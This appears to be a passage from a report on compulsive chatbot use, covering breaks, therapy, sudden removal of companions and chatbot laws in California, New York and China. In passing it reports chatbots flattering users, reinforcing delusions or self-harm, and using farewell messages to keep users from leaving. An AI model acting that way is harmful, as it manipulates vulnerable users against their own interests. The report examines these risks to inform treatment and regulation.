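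Hailey would need a different exercise, because she sought reassurance more than skill. She could write an email, read it once and send it without asking the chatbot how it sounded. She might then learn that an imperfect email rarely causes a disaster. Telling her to work harder on the first draft could make matters worse if she then spent an hour checking it. Better AI literacy may help people judge a chatbot's answers, but it might not reduce Hailey's use, since she already knew it was a problem.

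### Planned breaks and therapy

A planned break can test a person's control over their use, but the evidence that it works as a remedy is mixed. In the abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness but had no clear effect on problematic use. Reddit users who had tried to cut down or stop disagreed about whether it helped, and one could not stop using ChatGPT despite repeatedly deleting their account and chats.

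A break from chatbots is more likely to be informative if the person decides beforehand what counts as use, what they will do at the times they usually chat, and what will happen when the break ends. Someone who chats to fall asleep, for example, needs another way to fall asleep. A person who returns to the chatbot within a day has learned something about how well they can control their use. Treating the lapse as a moral failure would only give them another bad feeling to escape from.

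Complete abstinence is often less practical than it is for gaming, because an office worker may need a chatbot to do their job. Treatment may therefore aim to end particular uses, such as late-night role play or questions about whether a partner is losing interest, while allowing others. This requires clear limits, because a person who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet can start a personal conversation in the same window.

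Shen and colleagues list therapy, medication, monitoring and peer support as approaches that have helped people with behavioural addictions. Therapists who treat gaming disorder often use cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the thoughts and habits that maintain a problem. For chatbot use, a therapist could ask a patient to record when the urge comes, what they were feeling and what the chatbot gave them. They would then find and practise another response to the same situation. The record also helps the therapist identify which pathway is involved and choose a treatment, which would differ between urges after a quarrel and urges before a deadline.

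Medication may be appropriate when depression or anxiety contributes to problematic use. Monitoring can be as simple as a weekly review of screen time with a partner, though it may encourage secrecy if it feels like surveillance. Peer support reduces shame, but a forum about chatbot addiction can also keep a person constantly thinking about chatbots. The evidence for these approaches comes from other behavioural addictions, and a treatment that works for gaming may work less well when chatbot use is also part of someone's job. A proper trial would recruit people who had repeatedly failed to cut down, randomly assign them to treatment or a waiting list, and check months later whether they had regained control.

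### The risk of sudden removal

Taking a chatbot away abruptly can itself cause distress. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reported reactions like grief when Replika removed erotic role play. Many people also mourned GPT-4o. A parent who deletes a teenager's companion overnight may provoke the same reaction and lose the teenager's trust.

Unless the chatbot is causing immediate danger, it is usually better to agree on a date, reduce use in steps and put other support in place first. This matters most for someone with suicidal thoughts who confides only in a chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who themselves ended a relationship with an AI companion seemed to find more closure, which is a reason to let the person choose how to say goodbye. A company that retires a model can help by giving ample notice and letting users save their conversations.

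People should stop using a chatbot quickly rather than gradually if it is reinforcing a delusion or encouraging self-harm, because every further conversation may add to the danger. They should have professional help and someone to stay in contact with them when they stop.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on companion chatbots and minors, so their rules mostly concern the emotional pathway. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators to state that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

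An earlier draft came closer to regulating compulsive use. It would have required reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more, according to another analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The legislature removed that duty before passing the bill. The remaining disclosure duty may prevent deception, but the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know they are talking to an AI are still susceptible to its flattery.

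On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stricter law, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. The office of Senator Padilla, the law's author, says that only a parent can change the default settings, which include having notifications turned off.

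From July 2027, operators must also assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits, according to CalMatters (2026). Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue. The new law deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder.

Turning off notifications removes one trigger for compulsive use, and a time limit can protect sleep. But a time limit applies equally to an hour of harmless storytelling and an hour of desperate late-night chat, and a determined teenager may move to an app that doesn't comply with the law. Parental alerts could save lives, but they could also discourage a teenager from confiding in anyone, especially if the parents are part of the problem.

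New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers adults as well. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice is required at the start of a conversation, though it need not be repeated more than once a day for new conversations, and at least every three hours while a conversation continues. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law does not require them to remind users to take a break.

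China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and required providers to assess users' dependence and intervene in cases of addiction. It also prohibited emotional companionship services from obstructing users who want to leave, which would address the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found. But assessing dependence could cause harm, because providers would have to examine intimate conversations and there is not yet a validated test for identifying which users have a problem.

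California's rules will be hard to evaluate. Operators' annual reports under SB 243 begin only in July 2027. They will include the number of crisis referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, but that number cannot show whether minors have more control over their use. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. CalMatters reports that under the final version, the attorney general can request an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Researchers will need their own data, so they could survey teenagers in California and in states without such laws before and after July 2027, asking about hours of use, sleep and failed attempts to stop.
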